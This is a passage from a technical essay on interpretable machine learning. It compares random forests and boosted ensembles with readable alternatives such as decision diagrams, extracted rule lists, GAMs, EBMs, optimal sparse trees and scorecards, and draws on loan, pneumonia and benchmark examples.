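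*Large Random Forests* (Gossen and Steffen, 2019) turned forests of 10,000 trees into decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can rejoin, so paths that lead to the same remaining questions share them. For the 21 warning signs, paths rejoin when they have the same number of signs present and the same number absent so far. Each number runs from 0 to 10 before the decision is settled, so the diagram needs 11 × 11 = 121 questions, while the tree has 705,432 leaves.

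Gossen and Steffen's program merges the trees into a single diagram one at a time, keeping a count of the votes, and replaces the counts with the majority vote at the end. It deletes impossible paths as it goes, such as one that requires a petal to be shorter than 2.45 cm and at least 2.7 cm long. Without that step, the method would hardly have worked beyond 100 trees. On breast cancer records, the forest had a size of nearly 5.5 million and the diagram 3,760. On the voting records of the US Congress, the size fell from 988,358 to 1,148, and the average number of steps per prediction fell from about 69,000 to eight.

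This is a large reduction for exact models, and it suggests that much of a very large forest is repetition. But the data sets were small, and the diagrams are still not readable. The one for irises has a size of 1,267, although the data describe only 150 flowers. The diagrams may be this large partly because they have to match the forest exactly. Breiman's forest did about as well on the voting records with one issue as with all 16, so most of the 1,148 nodes in the voting diagram must reproduce details of the forest that add little to its accuracy.

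A diagram too large for a person to read can still be useful to a program. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts forests into decision graphs from which a program can compute the complete reason for a decision and all the shortest ways to reverse it. The time needed to find the complete reason is proportional to the size of the graph. This is consistent with the hardness results in the previous section because the graph may be very large in the worst case, but the computations were quick on the data sets tested. The loan officer could use such a graph to get a correct, short answer for one applicant without having to read the graph.

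### Training a small model on the forest's predictions

An approximate replacement can be much smaller, but it will sometimes disagree with the forest. If the bank makes its decisions with the small model, these disagreements matter only if they make the decisions less accurate, and some may even be improvements. But if the bank keeps deciding with the forest and shows applicants the small model as an explanation, the explanation is false wherever the two disagree, and Rudin's objection applies.

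Two models that each classify 80% of loans correctly can still disagree on up to 40% of them. Emine and colleagues compared their method with three older ones that choose which trees to keep without guaranteeing that predictions stay the same. All four methods kept the same number of trees from boosted ensembles of 100, about 28 on average. The best of the older methods agreed with the original ensemble on 87.6% of test cases, and its accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 85.6% for the original. A bank that had checked its forest for discrimination would have to repeat the check after using one of the older methods, but not after an exact replacement.

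Replacing an ensemble with one approximate tree is an older idea than the random forest. Breiman and Nong Shang proposed it in 1996 and coined the term "born-again trees", as Vidal and colleagues recount. They used an ensemble to create a new data set and grew a single tree from it, aiming for accuracy close to the ensemble's.

This can help because an ordinary tree soon runs out of records. If the bank grows a 200-leaf tree from 4,000 borrowers, the average leaf contains only 20, and the last few questions on each path depend largely on chance. But the forest can label as many invented applicants as the bank likes. With a million, the average leaf contains 5,000, so the program can choose each question almost without sampling error. The tree then imitates the forest about as well as a 200-leaf tree grown this way can. It also copies the forest's mistakes, and adding more invented applicants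 won't correct them.

The invented applicants have to resemble real ones. If a program draws each feature separately, it creates impossible applicants, as shuffling does, and the tree will use up leaves on them. The same problem made the exact trees so large. Mixing values from similar borrowers reduces the problem.

Distillation is a similar method for neural networks, in which a compact model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large model (the teacher). Often the student learns from the teacher's scores instead of its final decisions. An applicant with 51% of the forest's votes for default and another with 95% are both refused, but the scores show that the first was nearly approved. Vidal and colleagues note that such methods for networks remain approximate and typically can't guarantee that the student will behave the same as the teacher. A student that is also a neural network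 may be smaller and need less computation without being easier to understand.

### Taking rules from the trees

A short list of rules can also be taken from a forest. Every path in a tree is a rule, such as "more than one late bill, and a loan above three times monthly income". *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) shows formally that any random forest is a collection of such rules. The task is to choose a few that predict nearly as well as all of them.

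A method called RuleFit, published by Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu in 2008, treats each rule as a new yes-or-no feature and fits a linear model to these features. Let yᵢ be the outcome for borrower i, and let rₖ(xᵢ) be 1 if the borrower meets all the conditions of rule k and 0 otherwise. The program chooses weights wₖ that minimise

Σᵢ ( yᵢ − Σₖ wₖ rₖ(xᵢ) )² + λ Σₖ |wₖ|

The first part is the error. The second is a penalty on the weights, known as the lasso, and λ sets its strength. A rule gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so a large λ leaves few rules. The finished model adds up the weights of all the rules that an applicant meets.

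Another program, inTrees, produces an ordered list of rules instead. It removes conditions that hardly affect a rule's accuracy, then selects and orders a small set of the shortened rules. The first rule that fits an applicant determines the outcome. Such a list is easier to apply than a sum, but each rule after the first applies only to applicants the earlier rules did not cover.

In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from a US survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves each, or 32,000 rules in total, reached an R² of 0.55 on new data. Ten rules taken from it reached 0.50, while a single tree with four rules reached only 0.28.

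Their method can end a rule at any question along its path, whereas RuleFit must keep or drop the whole rule. A budget limits the number of rules or their total number of conditions, so the program can use most of it on short rules and keep a long one where several features interact. On a set of wind data, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that. A bank could likewise plot accuracy against the number of rules to choose how many to keep.

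The drop from 0.55 to 0.50 is small for such a large reduction, but the survey is the example used to introduce the method, and other data may be less favourable. The comparison with the single tree is also a little unfair, since a tree with ten leaves would probably have done better than one with four. Liu and colleagues prove bounds on the error of their rules relative to the best possible weighted combination of the same complexity from the same ensemble, but these bounds don't guarantee that any short list comes close to the whole ensemble.

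### Lists that change with the data

A short list can be accurate even though much of its content depends on chance. Suppose two candidate rules give different predictions for 400 of the bank's 4,000 borrowers, and the better rule would on average be correct for five more borrowers. In a random sample of this size, the difference typically varies by about 20 borrowers either way, so the worse rule would look better in roughly 40% of samples. With 32,000 candidates, many pairs will be this close, so the bank could retrain its model on next year's records and get a noticeably different list with about the same accuracy.

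Unstable rules matter little if the bank only wants good predictions. They are a more serious problem if people think the list shows what causes default, or if an applicant hears one reason this year and another the next although nothing about her has changed. Averaging over many trees reduces this instability in the forest's predictions, but picking out a few rules can bring some of it back.

SIRUS, a rule-extraction method designed to be stable, allows splits only at a few fixed points in each feature's range, such as the values that divide the borrowers into ten equal groups. Different trees then often contain exactly the same rule, and SIRUS keeps the rules that appear in a large enough share of the trees. This makes the rules less precise, because a threshold that belongs at €2,500 may have to move to €2,400. SIRUS can also lose rules when features carry the same information. If a rule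 about income would appear in 16% of the trees, but an equivalent rule about rent replaces it in half of them, each appears in 8%, and a cut-off of 10% removes both.

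## Which interpretable models rival forests, and can people understand them?

The small trees and rule lists in the previous section came from a forest that someone had already trained. A bank can also skip the forest and train a readable model directly on its loan records. Rudin and colleagues describe this as choosing, among all models of some type, the one that minimises

average error + C × (penalty for being hard to read)

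The penalty might count the leaves of a tree or the features a model uses. A larger C makes the learning program accept more errors to get a simpler model. Which type of model to use depends on the data. Rudin and colleagues suggest decision trees for categories that interact in complicated ways, and generalised additive models for continuous measurements such as those in large sets of medical records. They suggest scorecards when people need to memorise the model.

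### Adding up curves

A generalised additive model, or GAM, has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values it reads from them. With extra terms for pairs of features, the formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of a yes. β₀ is the starting value, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. Each fⱼₖ is a surface, usually drawn as a heatmap, with a height for every combination of values of features j and k. The link function g is needed because a sum can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, g is usually ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

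A linear model is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines, and that restriction is often too strict. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) gives the example of using age to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The risk should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't represent.

Suppose a hospital uses a GAM to estimate whether a patient with pneumonia will die. The patient is 78, has asthma, and has high blood urea, which suggests her kidneys are working poorly.

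| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.6 |
| Age 78 | +0.9 |
| High blood urea | +0.7 |
| Asthma | −0.4 |
| Age 78 combined with high urea | +0.2 |
| Total | −1.2 |

A total of −1.2 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) points out that a person can easily work out such a model's prediction by reading the values off the graphs and adding them. The table also shows how the prediction would change if the patient's details were different. Without asthma, her total would be −0.8 and her risk 31%, so a doctor might wonder why a lung disease lowers her predicted risk.

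An Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is a GAM that learns its curves with boosted trees. Ordinary boosting lets each tree use whichever features reduce the error most, whereas an EBM allows each tree only one. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the procedure, which starts by sorting each feature's values into bins:

1. Grow a shallow tree that predicts the outcome from the first feature alone. Multiply its predictions by a low learning rate, such as 0.01, and add them to that feature's curve.
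2. Work out the errors that remain, do the same for the second feature, and continue through all the features.
3. Go back to the first feature and repeat for a set number of rounds.

The program can also detect useful pairs of features by itself and add terms for them, according to *InterpretML* (2019).

If a bank runs 5,000 rounds over 30 features, the program grows 150,000 trees, 300 times as many as the bank's forest has. But the 5,000 trees for income depend only on income, so they add up to one curve, and the bank can replace all the trees with 30 graphs, one per feature. It can't do this with its forest, because each deep tree mixes many features.

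A GAM without pair terms misses interactions. In Chang and colleagues' tests on hourly bike rentals, adding pair terms cut an EBM's typical error from 100 rentals to 50, close to a random forest's 42. The hour of the day affects rentals differently on working days, when people commute, than on other days, and a single curve for the hour averages the two patterns.

### Finding the best small tree

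CART, the usual method for growing a tree, is greedy, meaning it picks the best question at each step and never revisits that choice. Rudin points out that it therefore doesn't optimise any measure of the whole tree.

In the earlier example of 4,000 borrowers in four equal groups, the risk depended on the combination of employment and repayment schedule. Suppose two of the groups still default 10% of the time, but the other two default 60% of the time instead of 30%. Splitting the borrowers by employment alone gives a default rate of 35% on both sides, and so does splitting them by repayment schedule alone. Neither split improves the predictions, so CART will either start with a weaker feature that helps a little immediately or stop.

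An optimal sparse tree is the tree with the lowest value of

(share of records misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ is the price of a leaf. If λ is 0.01, predicting repayment for everyone costs 0.35 + 0.01 = 0.36. A tree that asks about employment and then the schedule misclassifies 10% of two groups and 40% of the other two, which is 25% overall. With four leaves it costs 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so a search of all the trees would prefer it.

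The difficulty is that there are so many trees. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about 15.5 billion full trees that are three questions deep, and more than 10²¹ that are four deep. The program avoids examining most of them by calculating lower bounds on their cost. Once it has found the tree that costs 0.29, it can discard any group of trees that provably can't do better:

- A tree with 29 leaves costs at least 0.29 even if it makes no errors, so the program can ignore all trees of that size or larger.
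- Some borrowers have identical features but different outcomes. Every tree must give them the same prediction and get some of them wrong. If these unavoidable errors come to 20% of the records, a tree with nine leaves costs at least 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29, which leaves only trees with eight leaves or fewer.
- Suppose the program is considering trees that contain two particular leaves, and these leaves alone misclassify 27.5% of all borrowers. If they don't cover everyone, the tree needs at least one more leaf, so it costs at least 0.275 + 0.03 = 0.305. The program can drop every tree containing both leaves, however it would have continued.
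- A new leaf costs as much as 40 errors among 4,000 borrowers. If a leaf misclassifies fewer than 40 people, splitting it can't pay.

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin objects that he was grading the CART algorithm, and that CART's failure to find a good tree doesn't show that none exists. She reports that programs can now find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. The search is still hard in general, and continuous features make it harder because each possible threshold adds another split to consider.

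### Points on a card

A scorecard gives a few whole-number points for each fact about a case and converts the total into a risk. A bank's might look like this:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| More than one late bill in the past year | 3 |
| Loan above three times monthly income | 2 |
| Less than two years with the same employer | 1 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
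| Risk of default | 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 35% | 60% | 80% |

The woman who paid two bills late and wants €8,000 on an income of €2,400 gets five points, which means a risk of 60%. With a loan of €7,000 she would get three points, and her risk would be 17%. A scorecard is a simple GAM, since each feature adds a fixed amount. In this scorecard, the logarithm of the odds is the total points minus 4.6.

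Good points for a scorecard are hard to choose because rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model can erase their combined effect. If five features each have a weight of 0.4, they all round to zero, even though someone with all five would have odds of default 7.4 times as high as someone with none. Multiplying the weights by 2.5 before rounding solves this example, but when the weights are unequal, any multiplier will round some of them badly. Searching the whole-number scorecards directly, with a penalty on the number of features, is better. Rudin holds that properly optimised scorecards can match black boxes in many applications.

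### The asthma patients

In the 1990s, researchers in the US trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. However, a model made of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned the same. They decided not to use the network on patients, partly because it might contain other such mistakes that nobody could see.

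Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recounted this in *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* and trained a GAM with pair terms on the same records. Its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. The graph didn't explain why, but it showed doctors what to ask about, and they knew the answer. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

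Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die. With ordinary care, 20% of asthma patients would die, but intensive care reduces this to 6%. A model that predicts 6% for asthma patients matches the records. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would lose the treatment that kept their risk at 6%. Testing the model on further records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care. A model with the asthma term corrected would look less accurate in such a test.

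A GAM is easy to correct because doctors can change one term without changing the others. In the earlier table, setting the asthma term to zero raises the patient's risk from 23% to 31%. That is probably still too low for an asthma patient who is sent home. The records contain few such patients, so doctors would have to choose the term's value from their own knowledge.

Someone reading a model will catch only the patterns that look wrong to them. If intensive care had lowered the asthma patients' risk only to 10%, the same as everyone else's, the asthma term would have been close to zero. The model would have been just as dangerous, and a doctor would have been much less likely to notice.

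### Is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine shouldn't insist on models that doctors can understand. Doctors often can't explain why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still aren't certain how lithium stabilises mood. Treatments with a convincing theory behind them have also turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that doctors may reasonably rely on a black box if careful testing shows it to be accurate and reliable for a specific task. Insisting on a readable model could lead to deaths if it predicts worse.

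Babic and Cohen (2023) also accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather face that trade-off openly than rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold".

London is right that medicine can't demand a known mechanism for everything it uses. But the evidence for aspirin comes from trying it on people, while researchers tested the pneumonia models only on records of care that doctors had already chosen. A comparable test would let the model decide which patients go home and compare the deaths with those under ordinary practice. London's argument seems strong for a model that has passed such a trial, but many models have not. Rudin and colleagues mention black boxes in fertility medicine that affect which children are born and have never been tested in a randomised trial.

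Aspirin's mechanism was in the body, whereas an interpretable model shows only how the model itself calculates. The GAM for pneumonia doesn't explain why urea in the blood goes with a higher risk of death, but it lets a doctor see how much the model relies on urea, which is useful even if the biology remains unknown.

The size of the sacrifice London worries about is an empirical question, and readable models can also help people improve the training data. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very messy records, some about electrical equipment dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than a linear model. The power engineers could also comment on the linear model, which helped her team find problems in the data.

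### Do people understand these models?

So far, a model has counted as readable if its form looks simple to its designers. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether such models help their users (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had the help of a linear model, and the researchers randomly varied whether it used two features or eight and whether participants saw its weights or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. For every apartment but one, all four groups with a model saw the same prediction, so differences in their behaviour had to come from the presentation. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own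 price estimate.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing their model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs, even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people could catch an error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

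The numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they had seen any model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and some saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't get the message, but made no significant difference if they did.

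These results suggest that a readable model doesn't automatically protect its users from its mistakes. But they don't undermine the lesson of the asthma patients. The researchers knew which apartment the model would misprice because they could read its weights and see how much each bathroom added to its predicted price. Someone who checks a model for faults before anyone uses it is in a much better position to find them than someone who has to price one apartment after another.

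In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues surveyed 168 people who work in education and 168 who work in real estate to compare interpretable models with black boxes. The education group considered models that predict which pupils will fail, and the real estate group considered models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one of two black boxes, a random forest alone or a random forest with Shapley values, and one of two interpretable models, a decision tree shown as a diagram or a linear model shown as a formula. For each system, participants predicted its output for one case and named the feature that mattered most to it overall.

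Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task. In both surveys, participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. People were worst at naming the most important feature when they saw the tree. Among the 76 people who saw it in the housing survey, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third, so at most 30 can have been right. Of the 84 who saw the linear model, 71 chose the same feature. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the feature at the top of the tree diagram, or one near the bottom, regardless of the accompanying explanation.

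The finding is weaker than it sounds. All four systems came with a list of features shaded by importance, so people could name the most important feature without looking at the tree or the formula. Some people also misread the question about the most important feature and named the one that mattered most for the case in front of them. The study tested whether people could predict the output with a single yes-or-no question per system. The published test results imply that only about 33 people in each survey got one system right and the other wrong, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Nobody had to find a fault in a model or explain a decision to the person it affected.

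The study shows that people can often anticipate a model without understanding how it works, which Bell and colleagues compare to using a television. A loan officer who knows that late bills and large loans usually lead to a refusal will guess most of the forest's decisions correctly. These guesses are least reliable for unusual applicants, who are the most likely to need an explanation.

### When a readable form is not enough

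Pair terms make a GAM more accurate but harder to read. On the 24 data sets in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), EBMs with pair terms used an average of about 15 surfaces. For the bike rentals, the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven surfaces. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowered the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals in most cases, depending on the other features, so no single graph shows the full effect. The paper proposes drawing a separate curve for each situation, such as one for working days and one for days off. In a small study, 25 people answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly using such curves and 34% using EBM-style graphs. The 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning scored 65% and 31%. The researchers didn't vary the order of the two formats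 or the data set used with each, so practice or an easier data set may explain part of the gap.

The same model can also have different graphs. If high urea adds 0.7 to every patient's total, the program can store that 0.7 in the curve for urea or in the surface for age and urea, and the predictions will be identical. Chang and colleagues deal with this by moving as much as possible from the surfaces into the curves, a step called purification.

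Purification doesn't help when two features carry the same information. Suppose rent is always a quarter of income and an EBM has a learning rate of 0.01. If each tree fits all of the remaining effect, income's first tree adds 1% of it to the income curve, rent's first tree adds 1% of the remaining 99% to the rent curve, and so on. Income ends up with 1/(2 − 0.01), or 50.3%, of the effect and rent with 49.7%. The income curve then shows only about half of a low income's effect on an applicant's total. At a learning rate of 1, income's first tree would account for the whole effect, which is one reason for the small steps.

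Correlated columns can make faults harder to find. If the pneumonia records had also contained a column for inhaler prescriptions, which mostly go to people with asthma, the −0.4 for asthma might have split into two terms of about −0.2. With five such columns, each term would be about −0.08, small enough to overlook. Deleting the asthma column before training wouldn't remove the mistake, because the other columns would take over its effect.

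A GAM can also be hard to understand because it has too many curves. Rudin's idea of a simple model is one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. A GAM with Rotterdam's 315 variables would have 315 curves before adding any pairs. An official could read any one curve and list all 315 contributions to a person's score exactly. But if the score came from 200 small contributions, the official would have no short and accurate reason to give, just as the bank has none with its forest. Amsterdam's EBM had 15 features, so its graphs would fit on a few pages. A penalty on the number of curves can keep a GAM small, but this may make it less accurate.

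Readers can't understand even a small model if they don't know what its features mean. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to rate how well they understood the features in two data sets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about medical signs of smoking. The medical feature they understood least was "hearing (left)", probably because nobody had told them what scale it used.

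Rossberg and colleagues then trained trees and forests on either the five most informative features or the five most understandable of the ten most informative. In the smoking data, the second set replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes with waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL. Accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points, so the clearer features made little difference to accuracy here. Many readers would still have to look up LDL, a type of cholesterol. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people understand the resulting explanations any better.

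## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

In 2001, Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction, which fits this view. Researchers had not yet developed GAMs with pair terms, which are now among the strongest interpretable alternatives to forests on tabular data (rows and columns with named features, like the bank's loan records).

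The statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a widely used collection of data sets. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites him as an early opponent of the common view that complex models always predict better, which is a stronger claim than Breiman's.

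Whether 90% of the predictive power seems like a lot depends on how the difference is described. Suppose 20% of a bank's borrowers default. Always predicting repayment would be wrong for 200 borrowers in 1,000, and a complex model is wrong for 120. If predictive power means the reduction in errors, a simple model with 90% of the complex model's power is wrong for 128. The simple model keeps 90% of the benefit, loses 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and makes almost 7% more errors than the complex one.

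### Seven GAMs on 20 data sets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other common models on 20 tabular data sets, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with numerical ones. Two of the other models, a linear model and a decision tree, were also interpretable. The five black boxes were a random forest, two types of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) and two neural networks. After 68,500 training runs to find good settings, the researchers concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

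This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. A few data sets where a GAM matches the best black box are enough to refute a strict trade-off, in which readable models are always less accurate, but black boxes could still be more accurate on average. Twenty data sets are also too few to detect a moderate advantage reliably. If black boxes were more accurate on 60% of all such problems, about a quarter of random samples of 20 would still show them ahead on 10 or fewer.

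### Wins and margins on 51 data sets

*TabArena* (2025) is a larger comparison that its maintainers keep updating. From 1,053 data sets, they kept 51 that represented real prediction problems and had between 500 and 250,000 training records. They started with 16 kinds of model, including the EBM, and tried 201 combinations of settings for most of them. They agreed on the EBM's range of settings with its developers.

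The main results are Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses only wins, draws and losses. If one model has a rating d points above another, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 rating points means ten wins for every loss, and a lead of 160 means winning about 72% of comparisons. The ratings don't depend on how large the wins are. If a forest is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than a GAM on nine data sets and five percentage points less accurate on a tenth, its nine wins out of ten correspond to a lead of about 380 rating points, although the GAM is more accurate on average.

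TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error on each data set is lower than the given model's. The table gives the 2025 results for models that combine several of the settings tried, and the training times include the search for settings.

| Model | Elo rating | Average improvability | Median training time per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1564 | 6.4% | 6,565 s |
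| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1527 | 8.3% | 417 s |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1482 | 7.6% | 1,658 s |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1440 | 9.1% | 693 s |
| EBM | 1286 | 14.4% | 1,332 s |
| Random forest | 1197 | 14.9% | 373 s |
| Linear model | 967 | 28.9% | 238 s |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of data sets, and XGBoost should beat it on about 71%. An EBM had the lowest error on only two of the 51 data sets. The margins are modest, though. If the average improvability held on every data set, the EBM's error would be about 7% higher than LightGBM's. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures error as one minus the AUC, so if LightGBM had an AUC of 0.900, the EBM would have about 0.893. That means the EBM would give the defaulter a lower risk than the repayer in seven more of every 1,000 pairs.

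The EBM did no worse than the random forest. Its rating was 89 points higher, which means winning about 63% of comparisons, and its average improvability was slightly lower. The 95% confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap, so the EBM may not actually be better. But these results don't support a bank's decision to keep its random forest because it believes a readable model must predict worse.

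Models with nearly equal ratings can also trail the best model by different margins. With default settings, the EBM was rated 1198 and LightGBM 1197, so each should beat the other about equally often. But the best model's error was on average 16.0% lower than the EBM's and only 13.3% lower than LightGBM's, so the EBM's bad results must have been worse than LightGBM's.

Much of LightGBM's lead over the EBM thus appears only after a long search for settings. Combining several settings also raises a question about readability. For a numerical outcome, the average of several EBMs is still a GAM, because one can average their curves. But the average of several predicted probabilities is generally not a GAM, since each probability comes from a sum that the link function has bent. A bank could instead use the single best setting, which reduced the EBM's rating from 1286 to 1231. (Even this version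 averages eight models, each trained on a different part of the data.)

TabArena includes neither single-tree models nor scorecards, so it can't be used to test Breiman's grade for trees. Its linear model had the largest errors in the table, which suggests that the bank's choice of readable model matters a great deal.

### A GAM with every pair

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a different GAM on 300 data sets. Its curves are splines, which are short lines or smooth curves joined end to end. The model combines coarse and fine splines and learns how much weight to give each.

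The GAM ranked 11th of 29 models on 100 data sets with numerical outcomes. It ranked seventh of 32 on 120 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, and seventh again on 80 with more than two classes. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe these results as in the top third, though 11th of 29 falls just outside it. However, they ran the GAM with fixed settings, whereas the benchmark's creators had tuned many of the other models. They also numbered categories in a simple way that probably made the GAM less accurate on data with many categories.

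These places, like Elo ratings, depend only on the order of the models. For 22 of the data sets with numerical outcomes, the paper also gives the R² of the GAM and of LightGBM on ordinary test data. The GAM scored higher on 15 of them and was behind by no more than about 0.03 on six others. On the last, kin8nm, the GAM scored 0.61 and LightGBM scored 0.82.

The kin8nm data come from a simulated robot arm with eight joints. The position of the hand depends on all the angles together, since turning the shoulder changes the effect of every joint further along. A GAM with pair terms can represent how two angles interact but not how five do, which is probably why its loss was so large here. The researchers selected the 22 data sets for another experiment rather than at random, so the 15 wins do not show how often a GAM would beat LightGBM in general.

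The terms that make the model more accurate also make it harder to read. It includes a surface for every pair of features, so a bank with 30 features would have 30 curves and up to 435 surfaces. A penalty shrinks the less useful ones, but a loan officer might still have far more graphs than anyone could use. The researchers found that a version without the surfaces did worse. Their results are therefore good evidence that an additive model can be accurate, but weaker evidence that a model small enough to understand can be accurate too.

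### New cases unlike the old ones

Most benchmarks draw their test records at random from the same data as the training records. A bank's future borrowers may differ from its past ones. Suppose the bank has lent to people of every age and every income, but never to anyone in their thirties who earned between €2,000 and €3,000. A forest has no training records for this group, so its predictions for them come from leaves fitted to other people. A GAM fits separate curves for age and income, and the records of other people in their thirties and other people with that income provide some basis for both.

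Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this idea on data sets with numerical features and outcomes. A program searched each data set for a connected region that a simple model, trained on the other records, predicted very badly, and removed it. The researchers trained LightGBM and their own GAM on the remaining records and tested both on the removed region. Across the 22 data sets they compared, the GAM's R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average, and it fell less on 18 of them.

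Two data sets account for more than 60% of the total advantage, and the median advantage is only 0.12. One of the two concerns laptop prices, and both models have an R² below zero on it in one of the paper's tables. The researchers' own rule was to leave out such cases because both models had failed.

The excluded cases are more worrying for the GAM. On two data sets of computer activity, its R² in the missing regions was about −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was between −5 and −6 on both. An R² of −232 means the squared error was 233 times as large as if the model had always predicted the average. Adding these two data sets would change the average difference in R² from 0.25 in the GAM's favour to about 14 against it.

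Boosted trees give the same prediction to everyone who reaches the same leaves, which limits their errors where there are no records. A GAM's spline can rise or fall steeply in such a gap. So the GAM seems to cope better with unfamiliar cases most of the time, but its worst failures are much worse. A bank that uses one should at least check whether a new applicant falls in a part of a curve with no records behind it. The researchers suggest doing this by plotting the training records behind every curve and surface. This check is far easier with a GAM than with a forest.

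### Differences among readable models

Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with each other. Their study has no random forest, boosted trees or ordinary neural network as a baseline, so it can't show how much accuracy interpretable models lose. It does show how much a bank could lose by choosing the wrong interpretable model.

The researchers used 137 data sets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. They tested nine methods on the first kind and seven on the second, with some methods tested on both. For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came second, followed by a GAM made from small neural networks and a linear model with squares and products of features. Plain linear models and decision trees, which the researchers limited to six questions on a path, did worse than all of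 these. Breiman's grade of B for trees still seems about right for numerical outcomes.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had only a slight advantage and most of the others were hard to tell apart. Part of the reason may be that a model gets a yes-or-no decision right whenever its predicted risk is on the correct side of the threshold, whether the prediction is 55% or 90%. But Billa and colleagues still found no clear order when they used a measure that takes the predicted probabilities into account.

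Researchers tried to predict from a data set's properties which method would do best on it. This worked reasonably well for numerical outcomes. When one feature was closely related to the outcome, all the methods performed similarly, and when the relationship was far from a straight line, the linear models fell behind. They found no comparable way to predict the best method for yes-or-no outcomes. A bank predicting loan defaults therefore has little choice but to try several readable models on its own records.

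The study also offers evidence on Rudin's hope that better algorithms would make single trees competitive. Optimal sparse trees were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones but much smaller, which on this evidence is their main benefit. The search had limits on tuning and training time, and optimising each tree's fit to the training records doesn't guarantee better predictions on new cases.

### The cost of training

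In Billa and colleagues' experiments, optimal trees took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary trees. The GAM made from small neural networks was slower still. EBMs were faster than either but much slower than the simplest models. Symbolic regression always used its full time limit, because there are always more formulas to try.

These multiples matter little for the bank, which retrains its model only once a year. With default settings, the EBM in TabArena typically took 4.7 seconds to train per 1,000 records, compared with 0.4 for a random forest and 2.0 for LightGBM. If the time grew in proportion to the data, the bank's 4,000 records would take about 19 seconds. Trying all 201 settings would take about an hour and a half.

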